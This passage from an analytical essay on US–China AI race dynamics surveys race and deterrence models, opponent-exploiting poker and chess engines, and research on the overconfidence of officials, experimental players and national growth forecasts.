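where m is the *decisiveness* of the race. A lead of 0.2 wins 73 percent of the time when m is 5 and 98 percent when m is 20. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the earlier model returns.

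Less decisive races are usually safer, because a state gains less by cutting corners. Decisiveness also determines whether it is dangerous for rivals to know each other's strength. States that can see they are close cut precautions sharply, while states that can see they are far apart feel less pressure to do so. In a highly decisive race, close contests do so much damage that it is safer for each state to know only its own strength. In less decisive races, it is safer for rivals to know each other's strength. In the article's main numerical example, with enmity at 0.9, this switch happens when decisiveness (m) reaches 6.

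The space race shows how visible progress can speed up a rival. Before October 1957, the United States underestimated the Soviet satellite programme, and President Eisenhower gave speed a low priority. The Soviet Union then launched Sputnik, and the United States put a satellite in orbit within four months. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, since Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to fit its categories.

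One side's neglect of safety can also make the other side less careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a state which cares a lot about avoiding disaster takes fewer precautions against a careless rival than against a careful one. If tests by the loser of the race can also cause a disaster, both sides take less care, because each receives only part of the benefit of its own caution.

A rival's mistaken belief about the race itself may have the same effect. If it thinks a small lead will be decisive, it may cut corners, and a state that knows better may have to do the same. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore warned governments against hype about rapid progress. Their example, the excitement over large language models, now seems a poor one, but the warning applies to any technology that people think is more decisive than it is.

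### Models from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have used several newer models to study whether fear of the shared disaster can stop the race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), two states each choose either to pause or to race with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Winning safely is worth 1, losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − W, and losing control of the AI does harm C, which can be larger than 1. If both states think C is high enough, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. At lower values they may both race, or pause only if they trust each other. In another case, the leader pauses and the laggard, which fears catastrophe less, races to overtake it.

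Roussel and colleagues allow catastrophe to outweigh victory and present this as an advance on earlier work, but part of it is a change of units. Their payoffs correspond to an enmity of W/(1 + C) on Armstrong and colleagues' scale. In a winner-takes-all race (W = 1), a state has an enmity of 1 if it ignores the danger (C = 0), and 0.2 if it thinks losing control is four times as bad as winning is good (C = 4). A rival that underestimates the danger therefore behaves like a more hostile one.

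*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. If a state expects to suffer the same catastrophe whether it or its rival deploys the technology, it races no matter how large the catastrophe would be. This is correct if nothing the state does can change the risk.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their speed of development at any time, which gives each some influence over the risk of disaster. They think the firms could also represent the United States and China. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of a safety threshold, which rises at a fraction g of the maximum speed of development. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and λ a measure of the danger of racing.

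- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace.
- If λ lies between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and keeping to a safe pace are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, a safe pace remains an equilibrium and constant racing does not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Between them, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so a firm that wrongly expects its rival to race can start a race that neither wants. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain in this range, because hiding new capabilities for longer lets a firm that starts racing build a larger lead before its rival responds.

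Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), contains the most direct warning against assuming a foolish rival. In its model, each firm may suspect that the other is a "crazy type" that will never stop. If that suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms are rational. With the paper's illustrative numbers and an average delay of two time units in detecting a stop, the firms can stop together once each sees about a 9 percent chance that the other is rational. This threshold is low because the assumed danger is extreme. Faster detection of a stop makes it safer to stop first, but it also tempts each firm to wait for the other to do so.

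### Deterrence that needs a competent rival

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose restraining the race through the threat of sabotage. They argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, on its own. The rival could use the system to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other states would therefore sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, missiles, and a state that foresaw this would not try to build superintelligence. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

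Deterrence by threat of sabotage works only if the threatened state recognises a dangerous project and the state running the project believes the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect sabotage if any rival "believes it poses an unacceptable risk", so a false belief is enough to trigger an attack. They want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge and the most dangerous capabilities to stay in the hands of rational actors. A government can't sensibly rely on this kind of deterrence while planning on its rival's poor judgement.

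The main objection is that the threat has no clear trigger. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, contrasts it with nuclear deterrence, where the red line is an unmistakable attack, whereas AI research becomes automated little by little. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds that the United States could expand its computing capacity so gradually that China never saw a moment to act, or could dismiss Chinese threats as a bluff, since many of Beijing's past "final warnings" came to little. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that the scheme assumes other states can detect dangerous progress and stop it. Poor intelligence could also lead a state to attack a project that posed no threat.

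Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers, with or without their proposals. They suggest making fully automated AI research a red line and using inspections to reduce the guesswork. They also argue that a vague line can deter. No rival has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never said exactly which attack would bring a nuclear response. Limited sabotage could serve as a warning before anything worse.

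The power-grid comparison is weaker than it looks, because a state that attacks a grid knows what it is doing, whereas a company could move from heavily assisted research to automated research without accepting that it had crossed a line. A vague line may make a cautious developer stop earlier, but it also makes a false alarm more likely. Delaney puts the chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it at about 70 percent, the chance that it would then resort to sabotage at 60 percent, and the chance that the United States would then back down at 60 percent. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 percent. These estimates are one analyst's judgements, but they show how much the scheme requires of both governments at once.

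### Errors worth correcting

A state can welcome wasted investment by a rival that is behind, as long as the rival doesn't become desperate. It has much less reason to welcome a rival's neglect of safety, which makes the rival both faster and more dangerous. Whether the state should help the rival take more care depends on how much that help would also improve the rival's chance of winning.

Suppose that two states are equally likely to win, that ours has a safety level of 0.8 and the rival's is 0.4, and that enmity is 0.5. Our average payoff on Armstrong and colleagues' scale is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.5. If we share a technique that raises the rival's safety to 0.8 and nothing else changes, our payoff rises to 0.6. Sharing remains worthwhile unless it also raises the rival's chance of winning from 50 percent to above 75 percent. At an enmity of 0.9, that threshold falls to about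 53 percent, so a state that hostile would refuse to give almost any help that also improved its rival's chances.

But enmity in this sense depends on how bad each government thinks a disaster would be, as well as on how bitter they are toward each other. By the conversion above, even a winner-takes-all race has an enmity of only 0.5 for a state that thinks losing control would be as bad as winning would be good. Such a state also has good reason to tell its rival what it knows about the danger.

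Correcting a rival's misreading is riskier, because the truth may alarm it. A state should generally correct the belief that it is bent on domination. Mateusz warns that if Washington launched a crash programme because it wrongly believed that Beijing already had one, Beijing might start one in reply. The effect of correcting a belief about capabilities depends on whether the rival overestimates or underestimates them. Khrushchev would have done better to admit how few missiles he had, whereas the launch of Sputnik corrected an American underestimate and started a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues favour disclosure when the gap is wide or the race is not very decisive, and they suggest sharing technology with weak laggards or paying them to keep them from racing. When two rivals are nearly level and both think a small lead will decide the outcome, revealing who is ahead may be more dangerous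 than keeping it secret.

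## Experiments with game-playing programs and with people

The designer of a poker or chess program has to make an assumption about the opponent's skill, and can test how well that assumption works over thousands of games. Such programs are therefore a good test of Archidamus's advice to prepare as if the enemy's plans were good. In experiments with people, the players have to judge their competitors themselves, and researchers can measure how well they do it.

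### Libratus

In January 2017 a program called Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading professionals over 20 days. It beat each of them individually and won about 17,600 big blinds in total, an average of 0.147 per hand. The big blind is a compulsory bet that serves as poker's unit of account. The professionals shared $200,000, divided mostly according to how well they did, which gave them good reason to try.

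Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018), describe the three modules from which they built it.

1. Before the match, the first module groups similar bets and similar hands together. By the count in Brown and Sandholm's *Libratus*, a shorter account, this shrinks the game from 10^161 decision points to 10^12. The module then plays the smaller game against itself. After each simulated hand it works out what the other available actions would have won, and it chooses the better ones more often in future. Its average play approaches an equilibrium strategy for the smaller game, which Brown and Sandholm call the *blueprint*.
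2. During a hand, usually from the third of the four betting rounds, the second module calculates a more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand. It aims to leave the opponent no better off than she would be against the blueprint, whatever cards she holds.
3. Overnight, the third module looks for early bets that the professionals used often and that the blueprint could handle only by rounding them to a nearby amount. It computes proper responses to some of these bets and adds them to the blueprint by morning.

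Earlier programs that recalculated in mid-hand had assumed that the opponent was following the blueprint, so an opponent could take advantage by playing differently. Brown and Sandholm compared this older method with the one in their second module in three small poker games, where they could measure exploitability exactly. The older method did better in one game, cutting exploitability from 91 thousandths of a big blind per hand to 5.5, compared with 23 for theirs. In another, it raised exploitability from 41 to 397, while theirs lowered it to 10. Their method removed more than three quarters of the exploitability in all three games.

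The professionals spent their days looking for weaknesses in Libratus, and their bets revealed where it needed repair. Brown and Sandholm could have used the same data to find and exploit the professionals' bad habits, but they chose not to because, outside the safe methods described earlier, this would have made Libratus exploitable too. Repairing the program's own weaknesses doesn't carry that risk, and it works against every opponent, including new ones.

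They made one small exception. Some overnight repairs assumed that the professionals would keep using a particular bet size, and Libratus used those repairs only while the professionals mostly kept to that size.

The match shows that a program can beat experts by a wide margin with almost no theory of their mistakes, at least in a game like poker, where equilibrium play already profits from many blunders. Exploiting those mistakes might have worked as well or better, but nobody tested an exploiting version of Libratus against the same four players.

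### Later poker programs

Two years later, a program called Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker, winning 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 10,000 hands. Brown and Sandholm (2019) gave it a strategy that doesn't adapt to its opponents, and noted that outside small games, known methods of exploiting opponents needed too many hands to compete with human ability. With six players, an equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee against losing, so the evidence for Pluribus's approach is its results. Pluribus does allow for opponents who change course. When it plans ahead, it assumes each player can choose among four ways of continuing the hand, so it rates an unbalanced plan poorly if any of them would exploit it.

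*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) describes ReBeL, a later program that also approximates an equilibrium. It reached superhuman strength at two-player hold'em with far less built-in knowledge of poker than earlier programs. Programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2 beat top players at first, but people learned to beat them with practice. Brown and Sandholm suggest this may be because the training methods did not guarantee an equilibrium strategy.

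*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) describes a poker program designed to exploit its opponents. The program keeps a record of the opponent's earlier hands, and the researchers trained it partly against deliberately flawed players, such as one that nearly always raises or one that nearly always folds. In Leduc hold'em, a game with six cards, it won 1.10 big blinds a hand from such players, compared with 0.54 when the researchers hid the earlier hands from it. It did just as well against flawed styles that were absent from its training.

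The program also nearly broke even against an equilibrium player, but someone who always throws paper in rock-paper-scissors also breaks even on average against such a player. The greater danger is an opponent who studies the program and exploits its habits, and Murgoci and colleagues didn't test it against one. Nearly all their flawed players kept to a fixed style throughout.

### Chess with a piece missing

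Libratus started level with its opponents, but in handicap chess the stronger player starts in a losing position because he gives up a piece before the first move. Players call this giving knight, rook or queen odds.

A chess engine normally looks for the move that leaves it in the strongest position after the opponent's best replies. If it starts without its queen, every move loses to those replies, so the engine has little basis for choosing a move that sets the opponent a hard problem over one that loses simply. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the amateur player titotal describes playing Stockfish 14, an engine far stronger than any human, with some of its pieces removed. With all the pieces on the board, titotal's estimated chance of winning was about one in 1.3 million. When Stockfish had no queen, titotal lost only one game in ten. The two split four games when Stockfish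 had no bishops, but when it was missing only a rook, titotal needed about fifty games to get a first win.

The winning method was to avoid blunders and trade pieces at every opportunity. On the usual count of piece values, titotal began a queen-odds game with 39 points to Stockfish's 30, a 30 percent advantage. Once both sides had traded off their bishops and knights, the count was 27 to 18, a 50 percent advantage, and Stockfish had few pieces left to set traps with.

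Leela Chess Zero, an engine from the volunteer project Lc0, plays much better when giving odds. Its developers began with a setting called contempt, which lets a user specify how much weaker the opponent is (Lc0, 2023). This was enough for good play at knight odds, but Lc0's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that play deteriorated quickly as more pieces were removed. When a bishop was missing, the network often evaluated positions as if it were still there.

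The developers then trained special networks. In Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, an online discussion from December 2025, they explain that a Leela network plays 100,000 to 500,000 games a piece down against another network that imitates people. The two never swap sides, so the resulting network learns strong play for one colour and human play for the other. It can then look for moves that people tend to answer badly.

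An early version of Leela's network for odds games played 18 knight-odds games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in 2024, winning 14, drawing 2 and losing 2, a score of 83 percent. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) compares this with Komodo, a conventional engine that had won 3, drawn 8 and lost 10 against grandmasters at the same handicap, a score of 33 percent. The opponents differed, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

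A tougher test followed in November 2025, when 19 players met at a club in Jerusalem. Each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played at blitz speed, with only a few minutes per game. According to Lc0's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, Leela played 31 games without a rook and won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Its results matched those of a player rated 2321, roughly the level of a FIDE master, two titles below grandmaster. That figure may understate Leela's strength, because many of the humans were teenagers who were probably better than their ratings.

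The website that hosted the games also scored how closely each player's moves matched an engine's. Nobody beat Leela with an accuracy below 97 percent, and some players lost with 90 to 92 percent. Leela won by exploiting frequent small errors, in positions complicated enough to keep producing them. A state that waits for its rival to make one great blunder is relying on a much less dependable source of advantage.

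The supply of mistakes also depends on how long players have to think. Against leading grandmasters in blitz, Leela without a rook performed at about 2900, nearly 600 points above its level in Jerusalem. Leela moved at much the same speed in both, so most of the difference came from its opponents having less time. Practice also helps opponents. In Lc0's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight and scored over 86 percent in its first 300 blitz games against strong players. When the organisers allowed one more second per move, its performance fell by over a hundred points, though by then many of the players had experience against it. The grandmaster Jeffery Xiong had a losing record on his first day but eventually beat it by 20 to 14, which he credited to his many earlier games against a related version.

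### Why deeper search made Leela worse

Leela chooses a move by making many *visits*. Each visit follows a line of play one step further and scores the position it reaches. The program directs later visits towards the moves that have scored best so far, for itself and for its opponent.

Suppose Leela is losing and can set a trap. The network predicts a 70 percent chance that a human will fall for it, which would give Leela a 60 percent chance of winning. If the human finds the right reply, Leela has no chance. The trap therefore gives Leela a 42 percent chance of winning (0.7 × 0.6), while a quiet move gives it 10 percent whatever the reply. After a few visits, the trap looks much better. With more visits, the search finds the right reply and spends almost all its visits on it, so the opponent in its calculations becomes less like the human Leela is playing. The trap's score falls towards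 zero, and Leela plays the quiet move.

In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) proposed a simple remedy. Leela searches its own moves as usual, but after a set number of visits to one of the opponent's positions, it freezes the share of visits that each reply receives. In the example, Leela would still spend 70 percent of later visits on the line where the human falls for the trap. Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

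| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.43% | 36.76% |
| 800 | 35.25% | 57.81% |
| 20,000 | 25.40% | 81.73% |

Ordinary search improved as it examined more positions, up to about 800, and then got worse, whereas search-contempt kept improving. Against people online, search-contempt added about 150 rating points.

If the program freezes the replies too early, it overlooks good ones and so makes blunders. The developers now divide the visits between ordinary search and the frozen replies. Even then, one of them says in the discussion that Kaufman started, the program eventually refutes its own tricks during a long search and stops trying them.

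### Whether only the losing side should count on errors

The results from Libratus and Leela suggest that planners should close their own side's gaps when it is level or ahead, but may have to count on a rival's errors when it is losing. The evidence about the losing side is strong. With 20,000 positions per move, changing Leela's assumptions about its opponent's replies more than tripled its wins.

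The same assumption can hurt a side that isn't losing. Joshi gives an example from a game Leela played against itself, where the position was level and the best move kept it level. With the replies frozen after only five visits, Leela advanced a pawn because the result looked slightly favourable. A deeper search scored the move at −0.82, on a scale where −1 is a certain loss. This is one position, chosen to illustrate the method, but the developers' settings fit the same pattern. Before search-contempt, they limited Leela to about 800 positions a move at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds, so looking harder for the opponent's best replies helped when the handicap was smaller. They have also changed the search in Jerusalem's rook-odds version to look deeper once a position is no longer lost.

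The rule is still too simple, because an evenly matched or stronger side can also profit from a rival's errors. Murgoci and colleagues' program started level with its opponents and doubled its winnings by reading them. Stronger chess programs have long avoided early draws against weaker ones, although the Chessprogramming wiki's *Contempt Factor* warns that underestimating the opponent can be dangerous.

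Whether to bet on an opponent's mistake depends more on what a side gives up if the opponent plays well than on whether that side is ahead. A chess player in a lost position gives up almost nothing by making such a bet, because a quick defeat counts the same as a slow one. In the earlier chip example, the bet yielded nothing against a competent rival. If the robust plan had also yielded nothing against that rival, the bet would have been better at any chance of error above zero.

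States are rarely in that position. A country that is second in AI still has an economy, allies and technology to lose, so a failed gamble can leave it much worse off than a cautious second place would. Being behind does not by itself justify relying on a rival's errors. But a government that sees second place as equivalent to checkmate will gamble as Leela does, and whether that is wise depends largely on whether it is right about the stakes.

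Leela also doesn't always take risks to win. In Jerusalem it often allowed a draw by repetition when the human came out of the opening well, because its settings are meant for an opponent strong enough to score half the points at that handicap. Those settings overestimated weaker players, who gladly took the draws. Some of them would probably have lost if Leela had played on.

### People who overlook the competition

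Leela's model of its opponents is based on hundreds of thousands of games. People usually have much less information about their opponents, and experiments suggest that they examine themselves far more closely than they examine their competitors.

In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo asked groups of students to decide simultaneously whether to enter an imaginary market. If the market had room for four firms, the four best entrants won $20, $15, $10 and $5, and every other entrant lost $10. With nine entrants, the group's gains and losses would cancel out, and with ten the group would lose money. The ranking depended on chance in some rounds and on a test of skill or knowledge in others.

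More students entered when their own skill would decide the ranking. The effect was largest in sessions where Camerer and Lovallo had recruited volunteers by saying they could earn more if they were good at trivia. In the skill rounds of those sessions, entrants as a group lost money on average. They had forecast the number of entrants fairly well, but many expected to make a profit themselves while the other entrants lost money overall. Camerer and Lovallo called this mistake *reference group neglect*. Each volunteer knew he was good at trivia but did not allow for the others having signed up for the same reason.

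Fergus Bolger, Briony Pulford and Andrew Colman (2008) tested the explanation in *Market Entry Decisions*, with 96 participants and 24 rounds. Confidence again led to excessive entry when skill mattered, but it was people's confidence that they were good at the task, rather than that they were better than the others. This error differs slightly from contempt for a rival and is harder to notice, because the planner may have no opinion of the rival at all.

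For *What Competition?* (2007), Don Moore, John Oesch and Charlene Zietsma studied people who had founded companies, people who had considered it and decided against it, and participants in a market-entry experiment. All three groups showed the same habit: they explained their decisions mainly by their own strengths or weaknesses and gave much less attention to the competition.

Neglecting competitors can also make people too cautious. In *Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (2007), Moore and Daylian Cain varied the difficulty of the quiz that decided who would succeed. People entered too readily when the quiz was easy and held back too much when it was hard, even though the difficulty was the same for everyone. This qualifies Camerer and Lovallo's result, which people often cite as if it showed general overconfidence.

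Moore and Cain attribute the pattern to people knowing more about their own performance than about other people's. Suppose a student expects everyone to get 6 questions out of 10, then finds that she got 9. She reasonably concludes that the quiz was easy and raises her estimate for the others, but only to 7.5, say, because she has seen only her own answers. She now thinks she is well above average. After a hard quiz, the same reasoning would convince her that she is below average. Neither mistake requires vanity, and better information about the others would correct both. A government that knows more about its own laboratories than its rival's could make the same mistakes, overrating its relative position in fields where everyone is advancing fast and underrating it where everyone is stuck.

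### Guessing how far others will think

Overrating an opponent's reasoning can be a mistake, just as underrating it is. Rosemarie Nagel (1995) showed this in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*. She asked groups of about 15 to 18 students to choose a number from 0 to 100, with a prize for whoever came closest to two thirds of the average. A player who expects the others to choose at random should expect an average of 50 and choose 33. A player who expects the others to choose 33 should choose 22, and so on down. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0.

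In the first round the average was about 37, which made the target about 24. A student who assumed her opponents would reason perfectly would have chosen 0 and lost, and one who expected them to choose at random would usually have lost too. To win, a student had to think about one step further than the typical player. Guesses fell steadily over the four rounds, so anyone who kept relying on the errors of the first round soon guessed too high.

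The result has held up well in other settings. When the economist Richard Thaler ran the game in the *Financial Times* in 1997, he received well over a thousand entries from a better-informed crowd. The average was about 19 and the winning number was 13.

When the game has only two players, the lower number always wins, so a player who chooses 0 can't lose and doesn't need to predict the opponent's choice. In *The Two-Person Beauty Contest* (2008), Brit Grosskopf and Nagel reported that about 90 percent of students and 63 percent of the professionals they tested at academic conferences chose another number, apparently without noticing that 0 was safe. For a planner, this is a reason to look for a strategy that works against any rival before trying to guess what the actual rival will do.

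### Confidence in a war game

In *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), Dominic Johnson and colleagues studied decisions more like those of states. About 200 volunteers led imaginary countries in a dispute over diamonds, and could negotiate, arm or attack. Before playing, they predicted their final rank among 200 players. The average prediction was well above the middle, although the actual ranks had to average out to the middle. Players who rated themselves more highly were more likely to attack without provocation, and those who expected to do best tended to do worse.

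Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more often. Testosterone was related to expectations across the whole group but not among men or women separately, so the study couldn't distinguish its effect from those of other differences between the sexes. Johnson and colleagues also didn't assign confidence at random, so some other trait, such as a taste for risk, could have produced both the high predictions and the attacks. The war game also seems not to have been directly replicated as often as market entry or guessing games, so its results are better treated as suggestive than as a measurement of how confidence causes wars.

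### From players to governments

Both players in a chess game can see who is ahead. When the chess program Leela plays without a rook, its developers know about the handicap and can adjust the program for it. The American and Chinese governments, by contrast, disagree about the size of the gap between them and how much it matters, so neither can be sure whether it is ahead or behind.

The pieces in a game are also fixed, whereas the Peloponnesians gained a serious navy during their war. The poker and chess results therefore don't test what happens when a side plans on having more resources in ten years. The closest evidence is that people in the laboratory misjudged how they would rank that same day, which is little evidence of how people err when forecasting an economy.

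The students in these experiments decided alone, quickly and for small sums. A government has intelligence agencies, specialists and time, which could correct a leader who ignores the competition. But it also has officials who want promotion and leaders who rose by being sure of themselves. Camerer and Lovallo's keenest entrants were those who had volunteered because they thought they were good. Politics may select people in a similar way, but an experiment with students can't show whether the advisers or the selection has more influence. Policy exercises on AI use more experienced players but produce far fewer results to compare.

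States may also get slower feedback than Nagel's students, who learned the winning number after every round and adjusted at once. A state that misjudges a rival's chip industry may wait years for a clear result. By then both sides may have new leaders and new technology, and may explain what went wrong differently.

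## How accurate forecasts of rivals' failures and of one's own growth have been

A government that plans around a rival's failure needs to know how likely that failure is, and it usually relies on its own officials for the estimate. Past intelligence estimates, surveys of officials and economic records give some idea of how accurate such judgments are.

### Soviet bombs and missiles

In October 1946 American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union would produce an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. Their later estimates were less accurate. As Steury (2005) recounts in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, by July 1948 they had settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest possible. They repeated both dates in a report of 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

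The analysts had based their forecasts on Soviet difficulty in getting uranium. The United States and Britain controlled most of the world's rich ore and restricted exports of processing equipment, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 percent uranium. One 1948 report relied heavily on the assumption that the export restrictions were working. The Soviets were short of good ore, but they were mining poorer deposits in the Urals that Western analysts had no direct evidence of.

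In early 1947 the analysts had a report from a source at a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no likely use except in refining uranium, and the quantity implied up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts noticed that known Soviet uranium reserves could not support a programme of that size, and they trusted the reserve figure over the calcium evidence. Their worst-case estimate that June was that the Soviets would have a bomb no earlier than January 1950, and the Soviets had one before then.

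*Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, a 1948 CIA memorandum, reports that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the project's lack of progress the previous summer. That may well have been true, but it was weak evidence that the project would later fail, because a dictator who is worried about a project can also send it more people and money. The analysts also based their timetable on the American project, although the Soviets had spies, captured German scientists and the knowledge that a bomb could work.

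American analysts made the opposite mistake with intercontinental missiles. In August 1958, the National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* said the Soviet Union could have 500 ready in 1961 or 1962. According to a footnote, the number was arbitrary and measured capacity, not what the Soviets would probably build. Later estimates forecast the actual force, and the table shows their figures for mid-1961.

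| Source of the figure | Soviet intercontinental missiles, mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| 1959 estimate, majority view | 140–200 |
| 1960 estimate, Air Force | about 200 |
| 1960 estimate, Army and Navy | about 50 |
| September 1961 estimate of current strength | 10–25 |
| Later count | about 4 |

The figures for 1959 come from the National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, in which every agency agreed that more than 200 was unlikely. Even the lowest forecast was more than ten times too high.

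In the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, Greg Thielmann blames the overestimates of Soviet missile numbers on a confusion between what the Soviets could build and what they probably would. He also points out that the Air Force, whose figures were the highest, stood to gain from a large threat. Both points are fair, but they don't explain why the Army and Navy, which had no such motive and were trying to estimate the probable force, also overshot so badly. Part of the reason is that analysts worked out how many missiles a Soviet planner would need to attack American bases and assumed he would want roughly that many. The National Intelligence Estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) explains Soviet behaviour better. It concluded that around 1958 Soviet leaders had probably decided to deploy only a few of their cumbersome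 first missiles and wait for a better model, a sensible choice that the earlier analysts had not expected.

The same analysts were nearly right about medium-range missiles. Their 1959 figures add up to 250 launchers for mid-1961, and in September 1961 the new evidence indicated 250 to 300. They had been able to watch those missiles for years. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by Bird and Bird, describes how radar, intercepted signals and spy planes covered the Soviet test range, whereas most possible Soviet bases for intercontinental missiles went unphotographed until American satellites began working in August 1960. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but came closer on the intercontinental missiles, so assumptions mattered too.

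A planner who had learned from 1949 to assume a stronger rival would have made the missile estimates even worse, so no single correction fits both cases. Both cases are famous because the estimates were wrong, so they can't show how often such estimates fail.

### How often officials are right

A general who gives himself a 70 percent chance of winning a battle and then loses may have judged well and been unlucky. To tell, one has to collect many judgements and check whether people are *well calibrated*, meaning that the things they called 70 percent likely happened about 70 percent of the time.

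Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, ran the largest test of this kind on national security officials. He surveyed 1,894 officers and civilians from more than forty NATO allies and partners while they were studying at four defence colleges. Each participant judged how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Most statements were about current facts, but some were forecasts, which Friedman scored later. In most cohorts more than 90 percent took part, so the results can't be explained by only keen officials volunteering.

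Of the statements that officials rated 90 percent likely to be true, about 57 percent were true. When Friedman let some officials use words instead of numbers, 68 percent of the statements they called "almost certain" were true. Officials who answered 0 or 100 percent were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Officials' forecasts were more overconfident than their judgements of fact, though this may be because the forecasting questions were harder.

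Friedman also gave each official a *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false, so lower is better. Someone who says 90 percent scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false. Someone who always says 90 percent and is right 57 percent of the time averages about 0.35. Answering 50 percent to everything scores 0.25 and requires no knowledge. The average official scored 0.28, and 68 percent of them did worse than 0.25. The officials did know something, since the statements they considered more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the value of that knowledge.

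The wording of a question can also bias forecasts of failure. Friedman asked some officials for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and others for the chance of the reverse. Across 280 such pairs of questions, the two average answers added up to 110 percent instead of 100. People seem to find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false. A minister who asks for the chance that a rival's programme will fail can therefore expect a higher estimate of failure than one who asks for the chance that it will succeed and subtracts the answer from 100.

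The main weakness of the study is that officials answer a survey faster than they write an intelligence estimate. There is less research on finished estimates, and its results are less consistent. According to Friedman's review, David Mandel and Alan Barnes found that 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts were systematically underconfident. Nicholas Miller found that 199 American judgements about the spread of nuclear weapons were overconfident at first and improved over time. Friedman's figures probably make careful estimates that several people have debated look worse than they are. They are a better guide to the opinions senior officials give in meetings, which decide a good deal of policy. His sample included no Chinese officials, so his data can't show whether their judgements are better or worse.

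Two minutes of reading about earlier participants' overconfidence improved officials' average score from 0.291 to 0.274 (lower is better). This is a large gain for so little effort, but the average official would still have scored better by answering 50 percent every time.

### Forecasts of one's own growth

Governments forecast their own economies every year, and these forecasts are easier to check than forecasts of a rival. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel 2011) compared the official forecasts of 33 countries, most of them European, with what happened. On average, governments overestimated growth by 0.4 percentage points one year ahead, 1.1 points two years ahead and 1.8 points three years ahead. If growth fell short by those amounts in three successive years, the economy would end up about 3 percent smaller than its government had planned.

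Each percentage point by which growth fell short of the forecast worsened the budget balance by about half a percent of national income. In 2001 the White House forecast ten years of surpluses worth nearly $5 trillion, which helped it persuade Congress to cut taxes and raise spending. The ten-year outlook soon became a deficit of about the same size. Forecasts were also more overoptimistic during booms, when governments tend to commit to expensive programmes.

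Frankel found that strict budget rules made official forecasts worse, because governments under the euro area's deficit limits met their targets by adjusting the forecast. Frankel's *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* reports that most euro countries with deficits above the 3 percent limit predicted every year until the crisis of 2010 that their deficits would fall back below it. Chile avoided this problem by insulating its forecasts from politicians, and on average it underestimated its growth. Friedman's officials seem to have been overconfident because they lacked feedback, but a finance ministry often has a motive to bias its forecasts. Training is unlikely to correct that bias, but moving the forecast out of the ministry might.

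Frankel's data stop at three years, but plans for technology competition often run for ten or twenty. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, found that a country's growth in one decade is a very poor guide to its growth in the next. For example, differences in countries' growth in the 1990s explained less than 6 percent of the differences in the 2000s. If a country grows six percentage points faster than average in one decade, the best guess for the next is about two points faster than average. This tendency to drift back toward the average is called *regression to the mean*.

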